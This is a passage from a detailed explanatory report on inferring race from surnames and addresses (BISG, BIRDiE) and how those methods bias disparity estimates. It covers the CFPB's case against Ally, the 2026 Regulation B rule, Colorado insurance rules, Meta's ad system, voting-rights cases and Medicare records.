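Chen and colleagues tested thresholds on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded the applicants' own answers about race. The public records omit names, so they predicted race only from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract. At thresholds of 50%, 80% and 90%, the estimated gaps in approval between White applicants and both Black and Hispanic applicants were too large. This helps explain why BISG had exaggerated gaps in earlier tests, which critics cited in the dispute over the car lender Ally.

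The exaggeration tended to grow as the threshold rose. At 90%, applicants were labelled Black only if they lived in tracts that were more than 90% Black, and lenders approved these applicants less often than they approved Black applicants elsewhere. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% also increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

The error was smaller at 50% because two biases partly offset each other. Differences between tracts exaggerated the measured gap in approval rates. Within most tracts, lenders approved White applicants more often than their Black and Hispanic neighbours, and mislabelling these neighbours shrank the measured gap. The balance could be different in other data, so the smaller error does not make 50% the best threshold. For Asian applicants, the measured gap could be too large or too small, depending on the threshold.

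Thresholds also distort estimates of group size. In *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues studied about 1.6 million first authors in Web of Science, a database of academic publications. They used US data on the percentage of people with each surname or first name who belong to each racial group. When they used surnames, every threshold gave too many White authors and too few Black ones. The Hispanic share was too high at thresholds between 65% and 92% and too low above that. Rodriguez passes a 90% threshold because 94% of people with that surname are Hispanic, but few surnames are as distinctively Black as Washington.

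Two coders then looked up 300 of the authors online and judged their race from photographs, websites and CVs. The inferences were reliable from 70% upwards for Asian and White authors, but only above 80% for Hispanic authors and above 90% for Black authors. If the probabilities were calibrated, about a quarter of the inferences between 70% and 79% would be wrong in every group. The national percentages may therefore fit some groups of authors better than others. For example, if Black people are underrepresented among authors and 75% of people with a given surname are Black nationally, fewer than 75% of authors with that surname will be Black. But the evidence is limited, because the coders were also guessing and saw only 25 authors for each combination of group and probability range.

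Kozlowski and colleagues recommend using the full set of probabilities instead of a threshold. This is good advice for counting authors if the probabilities are appropriate for those authors, but it is less safe for comparing outcomes between groups.

### Weighting by probability

Weighting counts each person partly in every group. Someone with a 40% probability of being Black counts as 0.4 of a Black applicant, for example. A group's estimated denial rate is then

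sum of (probability × outcome) / sum of probabilities

where the outcome is 1 for a denial and 0 for an approval. Weighting keeps everyone in the analysis, but it can hide a gap completely.

Suppose 100 people named Johnson apply for loans in one county, 60 of them White and 40 Black. The lender turns down 20% of the Black applicants and 10% of the White ones, which makes 8 + 6 = 14 denials. All 100 have the same surname and county, so BISG gives each a 40% probability of being Black. Weighting the denials by these probabilities therefore produces an estimated denial rate of 14% for both groups. This method can detect differences between surnames or between places, but not between people who share both.

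Chen and colleagues prove that, in a large sample, the error in a group's estimated rate is

−(average covariance between membership and outcome, given name and place) / (group's share of the population)

The covariance measures how strongly group membership is associated with the outcome among people who share a name and place. For the Johnsons, it is 0.4 × 0.6 × 10 points = 2.4 points. Dividing by the Black share of 0.4 gives 6 points, the amount by which the estimate of 14% falls below the true rate of 20%.

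Weighting is accurate if race makes no further difference to the outcome among people with the same name and place. This is plausible if a manager screens job applications knowing only the applicants' names and addresses. The condition also holds for a decision made by an algorithm, if the user includes all the algorithm's inputs when predicting race. In most other settings, weighting will probably understate gaps, because a group that does worse overall often also does worse than other people with the same names and addresses. Weighting understated the gaps for Black and Hispanic applicants in the mortgage data.

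More accurate predictions would reduce this error, which disappears when every probability is 0% or 100%. But accurate predictions are hard to obtain even with much more information. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023) used the medical records of about 5.2 million American patients with self-reported race. More than 1,000 additional details, including diagnoses, allergies and insurance plans, added little information about race beyond what names and addresses already provided.

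### BIRDiE

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) introduces a different method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), which compares people with different surnames in the same place.

Suppose that in one county 80% of applicants with a certain surname are Black and 20% are White, and the lender turns down 18% of them. Of those with a second surname, 10% are Black and 90% White, and the lender turns down 11%. If *b* and *w* are the denial rates for Black and White applicants, then

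0.8*b* + 0.2*w* = 18
0.1*b* + 0.9*w* = 11

The solution is *b* = 20 and *w* = 10, a gap of 10 points. If the two surnames had equal numbers of applicants, hard labels would give a gap of 7 points, and weighting would give a gap of about 5.

Real data contain thousands of surnames, and chance affects the rate for each one, so no solution fits every equation exactly. BIRDiE instead fits a statistical model. It starts from the BISG probabilities and estimates the outcome for each group. It then uses each person's own outcome to update their race probabilities, estimates the group outcomes again, and repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change. The recommended version also uses data from other places when estimating outcomes for places with few people.

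BIRDiE assumes that surnames make no difference to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place, which is also the condition for the mislabelling formula. In McCartan and colleagues' example of party registration, this means that White voters named Smith and White voters named Thomas in the same area are equally likely to register as Democrats, which is plausible. Weighting relies on the implausible assumption that Black and White voters named Smith in the same area are equally likely to register as Democrats.

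The methods were tested on a million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than White voters to be registered Democrats.

| Method | What must be true | Estimated gap, points |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | Labels are almost always right, or their errors cancel out | 32.5 |
| Weighting | Race makes no difference, given name and place | 24.1 |
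| BIRDiE | Name makes no difference, given race and place | 48.5 |

All three methods used the same BISG probabilities. Weighting and BIRDiE need them to be calibrated for the target population. Calibration mattered more than accuracy in this test. Using census blocks instead of counties raised the share of voters whom BISG classified correctly from 76.2% to 79.6%, but only slightly improved the estimates of party registration by race. BIRDiE did better than the other methods mainly for Black and White voters, who made up most of the sample. The methods did about equally well for Hispanic, Asian and Native American voters.

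BIRDiE can fail when decision-makers respond to names, for instance if a campaign uses surnames to choose which voters to mobilise. It can also fail because racial categories are broad. For example, Indian and Vietnamese Americans have different surnames and may also differ in income, so surnames could predict income among Asian Americans. First names may be a bigger problem than surnames, since parents' choices often reflect their social class.

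To check whether broad categories distorted their estimates, McCartan and colleagues sorted surnames into nine groups by origin, mostly using the 1930 census, and allowed party registration to differ between the groups. The estimated registration rates changed by one percentage point on average and by 3.6 points at most. This suggests that differences between these groups did not seriously distort the North Carolina estimates, but the check would not detect discrimination against particular names within a group.

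Addresses can also cause errors if the outcome depends on where people live. BIRDiE deals with this by making separate estimates for each place. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) considers the simpler alternative of predicting race from the surname alone. Surname-only estimates approach the right answer as the sample grows but are less precise.

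### Regressions on inferred race

Auditors often use regression to compare groups while holding other factors, such as age, constant. Xin, Hooker and Huang tested the effect of replacing self-reported race with hard labels from BIFSG in such a regression (*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, 2026).

The data cover 1,851,858 North Carolina voters in 100 ZIP codes, each assigned the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and sex. The premiums are quotes for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. Racial differences in these premiums can therefore come only from differences in ZIP code, age and sex.

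Without other factors, a regression compares the average outcome for each label with the average for people labelled White. Each label's average is a mixture of the groups in it:

average for a label = sum over groups of (group's share of the label × group's average)

Black voters' premiums averaged $2.66 a month more than White voters'. But only 74% of the people labelled Black were Black, and 22% were White. If mislabelled people had premiums typical of their own groups, the average for people labelled Black would be $2.08 above the true White average. The average for people labelled White would be $0.37 above the true White average, because many of them were Black. The measured gap would then be $1.71, about a third smaller than the true gap.

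The gap that BIFSG actually produced was $3.42, which is 29% too large.

| Monthly premium above White voters', $ | Reported race | Expected from mixing alone | Inferred race | Reported race, with controls | Inferred race, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 | 1.74 | 2.27 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

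Controlling for age, sex, and the ZIP code's median family income, poverty rate and unemployment rate reduced all the gaps, but the gap for Black voters was still 31% too large when estimated with inferred race.

The cause is probably the same as in the example of the rich and poor neighbourhoods. BIFSG tends to label White people in mostly Black ZIP codes Black, and Black people in mostly White ZIP codes White. Premiums also depend on the ZIP code, so the mislabelled people pay much the same as their neighbours. BIFSG's labelling errors did vary with ZIP code in this way. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had above the number implied by the state's racial make-up, BIFSG's count of Black voters rose by about 22 relative to the true count.

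These data are unusually likely to produce exaggerated gaps, because the premiums depend only on a driver's ZIP code, age and sex. Real premiums also depend on driving records and credit, so an audit of an insurer could exaggerate the gap less, or understate it. Weighting might have worked better here, since drivers with the same ZIP code, age and sex pay the same premium regardless of race, but Xin and colleagues did not test it.

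### What to report with an estimate

Anyone who publishes an estimated gap should say whether it comes from hard labels, a threshold, weighting or BIRDiE, and explain why the method's assumption suits the outcome. Naming BISG is not enough, because the same BISG probabilities gave gaps of 24.1 and 48.5 points in North Carolina with different methods. Readers also need to know the reference data, the racial categories, the size of the geographic areas, and how many people the analysis left out because of a threshold or a missing name.

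Reporting results from more than one method is useful because, if they differ widely, the conclusion depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with the data. If there is good reason to think that a group does worse even among people with the same names and addresses, the weighted estimate can serve as a minimum for the gap. Users of BIRDiE should also report whether the result changes when they allow for differences between surname groups.

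McCartan and colleagues recommend checking estimates against a small random survey that asks people their race. In the lending example, asking 200 of the people labelled as the first group would measure the 25% mislabelling rate to within about 6 points. Allowing for that uncertainty alone, the corrected gap would be between about 9 and 11 points. The survey should also record who was turned down, because the correction works only if the lender treats mislabelled people like the rest of their actual group.

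Without a survey or a defensible assumption, the data may support only a range for the gap between groups. Xin and colleagues cite a proof by Nathan Kallus and others that inferred race is generally not enough to determine a gap's exact size. Among the 100 Johnsons, all 14 denials could have gone to Black applicants, making the denial rates 35% for Black applicants and 0% for White applicants. They could also all have gone to White applicants, making the rates 0% for Black applicants and 23% for White applicants.

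An ordinary confidence interval does not account for any of this, because it measures only sampling uncertainty. The North Carolina test had a million voters, so sampling error was negligible, but the weighted estimate was still 30 points too low.

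## Checking lenders, insurers and platforms for discrimination

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids American lenders to discriminate by race or national origin. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally bars lenders from asking applicants their race, except for home mortgages. Not asking may prevent discrimination by a lender who never meets the applicant, but a car dealer can see the customer. The loan file then reaches the lender and the regulator with no record of the customer's race.

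The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used BISG to fill this gap when it examined car loans and other credit outside mortgages. It explained and tested its version in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014). By then it had used the method against Ally, one of the country's largest car lenders.

### The Bureau's test on mortgage applicants

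The Bureau took surnames from the 2000 census and the racial make-up of small neighbourhoods from the 2010 census. If a hyphenated surname such as Smith-Jones was not in the surname table, the Bureau's program looked up Smith and then Jones. The program dropped people whose surnames it still could not find.

For the test, lenders supplied 216,798 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had reported their race. The Bureau had to drop 12% of them, nearly all because the surnames were unlisted, which left 190,435. The table compares adding up the BISG probabilities with counting only people who have a probability of at least 80%. The last two columns are calculated from the Bureau's counts.

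| | Reported by applicants | Sum of probabilities | 80% threshold | Recall at 80% | Precision at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 157,856 | 151,832 | 143,432 | 88% | 97% |
| Black | 11,871 | 14,262 | 5,210 | 39% | 89% |
| Hispanic | 11,073 | 11,516 | 8,314 | 65% | 87% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 8,646 | 9,567 | 7,411 | 73% | 85% |

Adding up the probabilities gave 20% too many Black applicants, while the threshold gave 56% too few. The CFPB suggests that the overcounts arose because BISG's probabilities are based on the US population as a whole. In 2010, 12% of American adults were Black, but only 6% of mortgage applicants were. The probabilities were too high throughout the range. For example, among applicants given a 40–50% probability of being Black, 33% were.

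BISG ranked people well. Its concordance statistic for Black applicants was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect ranking. But it was close to useless for American Indians. BISG assigned five applicants a probability above 90% of being American Indian, and all five had reported that they were White.

The Bureau used the probabilities directly in its investigations. It argued that a threshold would usually undercount minorities and could make differences in their treatment look smaller than they were.

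### The case against Ally

Ally bought loans from more than 12,000 car dealers. For each application it approved, it set a minimum interest rate, the "buy rate", based on the customer's credit risk. The dealer could then charge the customer up to 2.5 percentage points more, or 2 points on longer or riskier loans, and Ally paid the dealer out of the extra interest. So two customers with the same buy rate could pay different interest rates for reasons unrelated to risk.

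The Bureau and the Justice Department analysed this markup on more than 800,000 loans that Ally bought between April 2011 and March 2012. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2013), they put each borrower's BISG probabilities directly into their statistical models.

This can reveal a gap without identifying anyone's race, much as the denial rates for two surnames did in the BIRDiE example. The model estimates the gap from how steeply the average markup rises with the probability of being Black. But if dealers in mostly Black neighbourhoods charge everyone more, the estimated racial gap includes some of that difference.

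The agencies reported these gaps between minority borrowers and similar White borrowers:

| | Average extra markup, percentage points | Borrowers said to be harmed | Average extra interest over the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.29 | 100,000 | More than $300 |
| Hispanic | 0.20 | 125,000 | More than $200 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.22 | 10,000 | More than $200 |

The borrower counts cover April 2011 to December 2013. They include only minority borrowers who paid more than the average markup for White borrowers, so they depend on both the BISG estimates and that definition of harm.

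The case rested on disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral rule can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects, even without proof of intent. The rule here was Ally's policy of letting dealers choose the markup. An internal Bureau memo from October 2013 described the evidence at that stage as "strictly statistical".

In December 2013 Ally agreed to pay $80 million in damages and an $18 million penalty, and to monitor its dealers' markups or stop letting dealers set them. It did not admit the findings, and it publicly denied the allegations, according to American Banker's *CFPB, DOJ Using Force to Change Auto Lending Industry*. Because Ally settled, no court decided whether the gaps were real or whether BISG was good enough to prove them.

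### Who received the money

The agencies could measure a gap using only probabilities, but they had to decide which people to pay damages to. The best account of how they did this is *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy, Part II* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, who opposed the case. The report is partisan, but it quotes at length from the Bureau's internal slides.

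Bureau staff first considered paying everyone in proportion to their probability of belonging to a minority. Someone with a 40% probability who had paid $200 too much would receive $80. This would have reached more minority borrowers but also sent money to many White ones. The alternative was to pay full damages to everyone whose probability was above a threshold. According to the slides, that threshold would have to be as low as 30–40% for the number of recipients to match the estimated number of victims.

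The Bureau also had to decide whether to ask people their race. Its staff wanted to pay those with the highest probabilities unless they opted out. The Justice Department objected that White borrowers would receive cheques, and wanted everyone to confirm that they were eligible. Bureau staff estimated that if everyone with a probability above 50% had to return a form, only 36,000 to 143,000 people would be paid, although the Bureau had already announced that there were more than 235,000 victims.

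The agencies settled on three groups, using each person's combined probability of being Black, Hispanic, or Asian or Pacific Islander.

| Combined probability | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Paid unless they opted out | 201,212 letters; 0.46% opted out |
| 50–95% | Paid if they signed a form saying that they or a co-borrower belonged to one of the groups | 218,457 letters; 47.9% returned the form |
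| Below 50% | No letter, but could apply through a website | 94 borrowers applied |

About two thirds of the people who qualified therefore never had to confirm their race, and some of them were probably White. In the mortgage test, 10.5% of applicants with less than a 10% probability of being White had reported being White. Even if the rate in Ally's top group was half that, about 10,000 White people would have qualified without confirming their race, though some would have had an eligible co-borrower.

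The procedure produced 235,319 eligible loans, almost exactly the number announced two years earlier. A Bureau official told committee staff that this "validated the proxy methodology". It did not, because the total depended on the cut-offs the Bureau had chosen and on how many borrowers responded to the mailed form. A borrower might ignore the form because they were White, or because they took it for junk mail. To validate the methodology, the Bureau would have had to ask a random sample of borrowers their race, including those with low probabilities, and compare the answers with BISG's estimates.

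The committee's staff also objected to adding together the probabilities for different minorities. Someone with a 32% probability of belonging to each of the three groups would be paid automatically, while someone with a 94% probability of being Black might have to return a form. This objection is weak because members of all three groups were eligible, so the combined probability was the right one.

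Their objection to the definition of harm is stronger. A borrower counted as overcharged if the markup on the loan was above the White average, but many White borrowers also paid more than that average. A minority borrower could have paid more because of discrimination or poor bargaining, and the data did not show which. The average gap might be evidence of discrimination against a group, but it did not identify the borrowers who had suffered it.

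The payments ranged from $100 to $520. The CFPB's *Harmed Ally borrowers have been sent $80 million in damages* reports that they went to about 301,000 borrowers and co-borrowers, and that Ally paid another $38.9 million for loans made in 2014. Other lenders settled without publicity. The CFPB reported that its confidential examinations of car lenders had led to payments of about $56 million for up to 190,000 borrowers.

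### The industry's critique

*Fair Lending* (Baines and Courchane, 2014) made the most detailed case against BISG, the Bureau's method. The American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, commissioned the study from Baines and Courchane, who were consultants at Charles River Associates. They examined 8.2 million car loans from 2012 and 2013 and concluded that BISG was biased and probably exaggerated racial gaps in markups.

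F&I and Showroom reported from the AFSA study that BISG "accurately identified a customer's race only 25% of the time". Inside Mortgage Finance's *AFSA Study Disputes Bureau’s Indirect Auto Finance Methodology* ties a main finding of the study to an 80% threshold for Black applicants. The 25% is therefore probably recall at that threshold, meaning the share of Black applicants who scored above it. That share was 39% in the Bureau's own data. In the Bureau's test, 89% of the people above the threshold were Black, so the 25% does not mean that three quarters of the labels were wrong. The Bureau did not use a threshold to estimate Ally's markup gaps.

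NADA, the car dealers' association, cites errors of 20% and up to 41%. The first figure matches the overcount of Black applicants in the Bureau's test. Such an overcount affects the estimated number of victims more than the estimated gap per borrower. In the lowest probability band of that test, applicants had an average probability of being Black of 1.2%, and 0.9% were Black. In the highest band, the figures were 96% and 92%. Replacing the probabilities with the true shares would hardly change the slope between the two bands, so it would hardly change an estimated markup gap. But a 20% overcount could add thousands of people to the number said to be harmed.

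Baines and Courchane make a more serious criticism, arguing that combining loans from many dealers can create a racial gap even when no dealer discriminates. Suppose one dealer adds 1 percentage point to every customer's rate and another adds half a point. If the first has 80 Black and 20 White customers and the second has 20 Black and 80 White ones, Black customers pay an average markup of 0.9 points and White customers 0.6. This 0.3-point gap doesn't depend on BISG's accuracy, since it would be the same if every customer's race were known.

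Whether that gap is discrimination by Ally is a legal question. A disparate impact claim does not require that any dealer be prejudiced, and the agencies held that Ally's policy was responsible for the result across all its dealers. The critics thought the fair comparison was between customers of the same dealer. They also wanted to control for the metropolitan area, the month, whether the car was new, and the customer's broad credit category. After making such adjustments and correcting for BISG's errors, they found the differences in markup "largely explained". The agencies had considered the additional factors Ally proposed, but decided Ally had not shown that these factors reflected legitimate business needs.

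Baines and Courchane also proposed excluding anyone with a probability below 50% of belonging to a protected group from any calculation of harm, and requiring all recipients of payments to confirm that they belonged to one. The Bureau later used 50% as the cut-off for its letters to Ally's borrowers, but required confirmation only from those below 95%.

### The Bureau's reply

Richard Cordray, then the Bureau's director, told Congress in March 2015 that the Bureau disagreed with the study (*Cordray*, Auto Dealer Today, 2015). When lawmakers raised BISG's error rates again that September, he replied, "'Accurate' is in the eye of the beholder" (*CFPB Accused of Using Junk Science to Regulate Auto Lending*, F&I and Showroom).

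Officials defended their method more clearly in internal documents. According to American Banker's *House GOP Accuses CFPB of Improper Auto Lending Crackdown*, they knew it could overstate discrimination but preferred this to understating it. That preference is reasonable when deciding which lenders to examine more closely, because an examiner can discard a false alarm. It is harder to justify when calculating damages, because the lender has to pay them.

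Congress later overturned the guidance behind the case, a March 2013 bulletin that held lenders responsible for discriminatory markups by dealers. The House voted to rescind it in November 2015, with 88 Democrats joining 244 Republicans, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Consumer Watchdog Pushed Discrimination Case on Vulnerable Firm*. In 2018 both chambers passed a resolution of disapproval, and President Trump signed it on 21 May. The bulletin lost all force, but the CFPB notes that ECOA and Regulation B did not change. Regulators could still have used BISG to bring a case like Ally's.

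### The 2026 credit rule

In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules based on the legal theory of disparate impact, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026). That November, the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B. It published the final rule on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July.

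Regulation B used to say that an "effects test" might apply to credit decisions. The new text states that ECOA does not authorise disparate impact claims, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* calls this the first time in nearly 50 years that the regulator has taken that position. The Bureau adopted the change even though most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it.

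The Bureau reasoned partly that the Supreme Court has not recognised disparate impact under every anti-discrimination law, as Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* explains. When the Court recognised it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it relied partly on that act's wording about the effects of a decision, and ECOA has no such wording. Supporters of the old rule point to ECOA's legislative history, in which congressional committees endorsed an effects test for credit.

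The CFPB's final rule removes disparate impact as a legal theory, but lenders and regulators may still estimate race with BISG. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) wrongly equates the theory with statistical analysis. The rule changes how much a statistical estimate can prove. Under the old reading, a gap caused by a neutral policy could be a violation unless the lender had a legitimate business reason for the policy. Now the Bureau has to show that a lender treated people differently because of their race. A gap found with BISG can help an examiner decide which loan files to compare, but it will seldom establish intent. A case like Ally's, with only statistical evidence, would probably fail.

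The courts may not accept the Bureau's reading. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* treats this as an open question, and since 2024 federal judges have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, written for lawyers who represent consumers, describes a suit in the federal court for the District of Columbia to strike down the rule. The suit was pending when the article appeared.

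Lenders have other reasons to keep testing. Borrowers can sue under ECOA for up to five years after a violation, long enough for a court or a new administration to restore the old reading. The Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages, though lenders need proxies there only for applicants who did not state their race. State laws also apply. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, partly over claims that its automated underwriting had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Such laws rarely require a particular method for estimating race, but an investigator without a record of race has few alternatives to a proxy.

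### Insurance in Colorado

Colorado has gone further than most states in prescribing how insurers should test for discrimination. A 2021 law bars insurers from using outside data, such as credit or purchasing records, or algorithms based on such data, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other protected characteristics. Insurers seldom know their customers' race, so in September 2023 the state's insurance division published a draft rule that would require life insurers to estimate it with BIFSG.

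Under the draft, an insurer would use regression to compare approval rates and prices between White applicants and those estimated to be Black, Hispanic, or Asian or Pacific Islander. The regression could control for age, sex, tobacco use, and the type and size of the policy. The insurer would have to find out whether particular outside data contributed to any statistically significant difference of at least 5 percentage points in approval rates or at least 5% in the price per $1,000 of cover.

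With a fixed cut-off, errors in the proxy can change whether an insurer passes. In Xin and colleagues' car insurance data, BIFSG made the gap for Black drivers look about 30% larger than it was. An error of that size would turn a true price difference of 4% into 5.2% and trigger further tests. In other data, BIFSG could shrink a true difference of 6% to less than 5%, and the insurer would pass.

The draft covered only life insurance. A separate rule requires insurers to supervise their use of outside data and document how they test for unfair discrimination, but lets them choose the method. Colorado extended that rule from life insurance to private car insurance and health plans in October 2025, when the BIFSG test was still a draft.

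### Meta and LinkedIn

Advertising platforms can create racial differences in who sees an ad, even when the advertiser intended none. A landlord may ask Facebook to show an ad to all adults in a city, but Facebook's algorithm then selects the people it predicts will respond. In June 2022 the Justice Department accused Meta, Facebook's owner, of violating the Fair Housing Act in this way, and Meta settled the same day.

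Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who have seen an advertisement so far with everyone the advertiser's settings allow to see it. It estimates the racial make-up of both groups with BISG and adds random noise to the totals to protect individuals. If the groups' estimated make-up differs too much, the system changes how strongly the advertisement competes for the next viewers. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the difference in estimated race to 10% or less for 81% of housing advertisements shown more than 300 times. The target for sex, which most users state in their profiles, was 91.7% of these advertisements.

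These targets are based on estimated race, so Meta could meet them while real differences remained. For example, if the algorithm rarely showed an advertisement to Black people in mostly White suburbs, their absence would hardly change the estimated Black share of the audience, because BISG gives many of them a low probability of being Black. Court oversight of the settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026, after which Meta could change or drop the system without breaching the settlement.

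LinkedIn uses estimates of race to check whether its algorithms work equally well for different groups of American members. The method, which its researchers described in 2024, combines BISG with the self-reported race of a small share of members. The self-reports are valuable because LinkedIn's members differ from the general population. A similar mismatch made the CFPB overcount Black mortgage applicants.

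The method also limits what LinkedIn's own staff can learn. Secure two-party computation lets two computers calculate a joint result without either seeing the other's data, so analysts can measure an algorithm's performance by group without obtaining a list of members and their probable races. Random noise added to the result makes it hard to work out any one member's race from the totals. These steps protect members' privacy but do not make the estimates of race more accurate.

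## Measuring inequality in voting, health, taxation and science

Like lenders, people who study voting, health and taxation often lack reliable records of race. American ballots are secret, most states do not ask voters their race, and tax returns have no question about it. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, records race, but often inaccurately. Courts, agencies and researchers in these fields want to compare groups, so errors about individuals matter to them only when they distort the comparison.

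### How groups vote when ballots are secret

Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 prohibits election rules that give minority voters less opportunity than others to elect the candidates they prefer. Under a 1986 Supreme Court decision, *Thornburg v. Gingles*, challengers had to show that the minority mostly votes for the same candidates and that the White majority usually votes as a bloc to defeat them. Both points require an estimate of how each group voted.

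Ecological inference produces this estimate by comparing precincts. Suppose minority voters cast 80% of the votes in one precinct and 20% in another, and a candidate wins 74% in the first and 26% in the second. If *m* and *w* are the candidate's percentage support among minority and White voters, and each group votes the same way in both precincts, then

0.8*m* + 0.2*w* = 74
0.2*m* + 0.8*w* = 26

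The solution is *m* = 90 and *w* = 10. Real analyses use many precincts and let each group's support vary between them.

An analyst estimates each precinct's racial shares by adding up the BISG probabilities of everyone who voted there, without assigning any voter a single race. Errors in the shares still affect the result. If BISG made these precincts look more segregated than they are, with minority shares of 85% and 15%, the same votes would imply support of 84% and 16%, which understates the divide. BISG probably errs in this direction when White people with Hispanic surnames live near Hispanic families. If it made the precincts look too similar, the divide would seem too large.

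### The East Ramapo school board

East Ramapo is a school district in Rockland County, New York. According to *Clerveaux v. E. Ramapo Cent. Sch. Dist* (2021), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, about 66% of residents were White, 19% Black and 11% Latino. Most White families belonged to Orthodox and Hasidic Jewish communities and sent their children to private religious schools, while 92% of public school pupils were Black or Latino. All the district's voters voted on every school board seat. Black and Latino residents sued in 2017, arguing that this system prevented them from electing the candidates they preferred.

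Their expert, the political scientist Matthew Barreto, ran BISG on the names and addresses of people who had voted, then used ecological inference. He found that Black and Latino voters supported the same candidates, and that White voters defeated those candidates in every contested election from 2013 to 2018. The district's expert, John Alford, also used ecological inference, but took the racial make-up of each precinct from census survey estimates of adult citizens. He concluded that the evidence did not show a cohesive minority vote or legally significant polarisation.

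The trial court preferred Barreto's analysis, and the appeals court upheld its decision in January 2021. The survey covered only about a tenth of the population, and its areas did not match the precincts. It also counted citizens who had not voted, which is probably the most important objection because turnout can differ greatly between groups in a school board election.

The court's discussion of BISG's accuracy was less sound. It wrote that BISG's estimates matched self-reported race over 90% of the time, citing 95% for Hispanic people and 93% for Black and White people. These figures are almost certainly concordance statistics, not rates of correct classification. BISG misclassified about a third of Black voters in Argyle and Barber's tests.

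The confusion may not have affected the outcome, since Barreto added up probabilities instead of labelling voters. He testified that errors often cancel out when aggregated. This is true only if the probabilities are calibrated for these voters, which nobody could check directly without their self-reported race. But Barreto had tested his conclusions with five other methods, including one that used the citizenship data, and the results of all five supported them. The district was also highly segregated, which made addresses unusually informative about race.

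### After *Louisiana v. Callais*

On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court made such cases much harder to win. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) explains that challengers to an electoral map must now show racial bloc voting "that cannot be explained by partisan affiliation". They also need evidence that supports a strong inference of intentional discrimination. According to JURIST's *Divided Supreme Court affirms Louisiana gerrymander ruling, raises bar for voting rights* (2026), Justice Alito wrote that a state is not liable if the challenger cannot separate race from politics.

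Challengers still need to know how racial groups vote, so in most states they have to estimate voters' race. But showing that Black and White voters support different candidates is no longer enough. The evidence in *Callais* was insufficient because it did not control for party, and perfect data on race would not have fixed that.

Controlling for party also requires BISG's probabilities to be accurate within each party, not just overall. Suppose BISG correctly gives each of 100 voters a 40% probability of being Black. If 36 of the 40 Black voters and 20 of the 60 White voters are Democrats, then 64% of the Democrats are Black, but only 9% of the other voters are. An analyst who applied the 40% figure to a Democratic primary would greatly underestimate the Black share of its voters. Including party in the race prediction would fix this, provided the analyst knew how race and party were related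 in that area.

The East Ramapo plaintiffs would probably find their case harder to win today, although *Callais* concerned a congressional map rather than a school board elected by the whole district. The Second Circuit held that they did not have to prove that race caused the election results, and relied on a view of Section 2 that the Supreme Court has since narrowed.

### Who elects the Los Angeles City Council

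Estimates of voters' race are also useful outside court. In *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms*, Cannon and Rosenman (2026) studied proposals to enlarge the 15-member Los Angeles City Council. They used the software that Imai and colleagues had improved to estimate each voter's race from their census block and their first, middle and last names. They then examined the roughly 870,000 people who had voted in the elections that decided the current council seats.

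| | Share of city population | Estimated share of these voters | Estimated share of the group's voters who backed the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8% | 8% | 70% |
| White | 29% | 43% | 62% |
| Hispanic | 47% | 33% | 56% |
| Asian | 12% | 10% | 52% |

The population figures include children and non-citizens, so low turnout explains only part of the Hispanic shortfall. Errors in the race estimates are unlikely to have caused the shortfall, and the true one could be larger. BISG starts from the racial make-up of all residents, so it tends to overstate the Hispanic share of voters where many Hispanic residents cannot vote. Filipinos with Spanish surnames also inflate the estimate.

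The last column is less certain because it depends on a second model, which estimates each voter's choice from characteristics such as party, age and probable race, and fits the estimates to the results for 1,600 to 2,000 groups of ballots. Black voters are concentrated in a few districts, where the results are good evidence of how they voted. Asian voters make up no more than 19% of registered voters in any district, so the figure for them depends more on the model's assumptions. Cannon and Rosenman report no test of the race estimates on Los Angeles voters.

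To see whether a larger council would help minorities, they generated 300,000 random maps for each of several council sizes. The typical share of districts where most voters were Hispanic hardly changed as the council grew from 15 to 33 seats. Three-member districts helped more, because under the proposed ranked voting system a candidate could win with just over 25% of the vote. A city commission still recommended 25 single-member districts, and the council declined to put the plan on the 2026 ballot.

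### Medicare's estimates

Medicare's managers want to know whether different groups receive equally good care. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) compared Medicare's race records with the self-reported race of nursing home residents. The records were less accurate for people listed as American Indian, Asian or Hispanic than for others.

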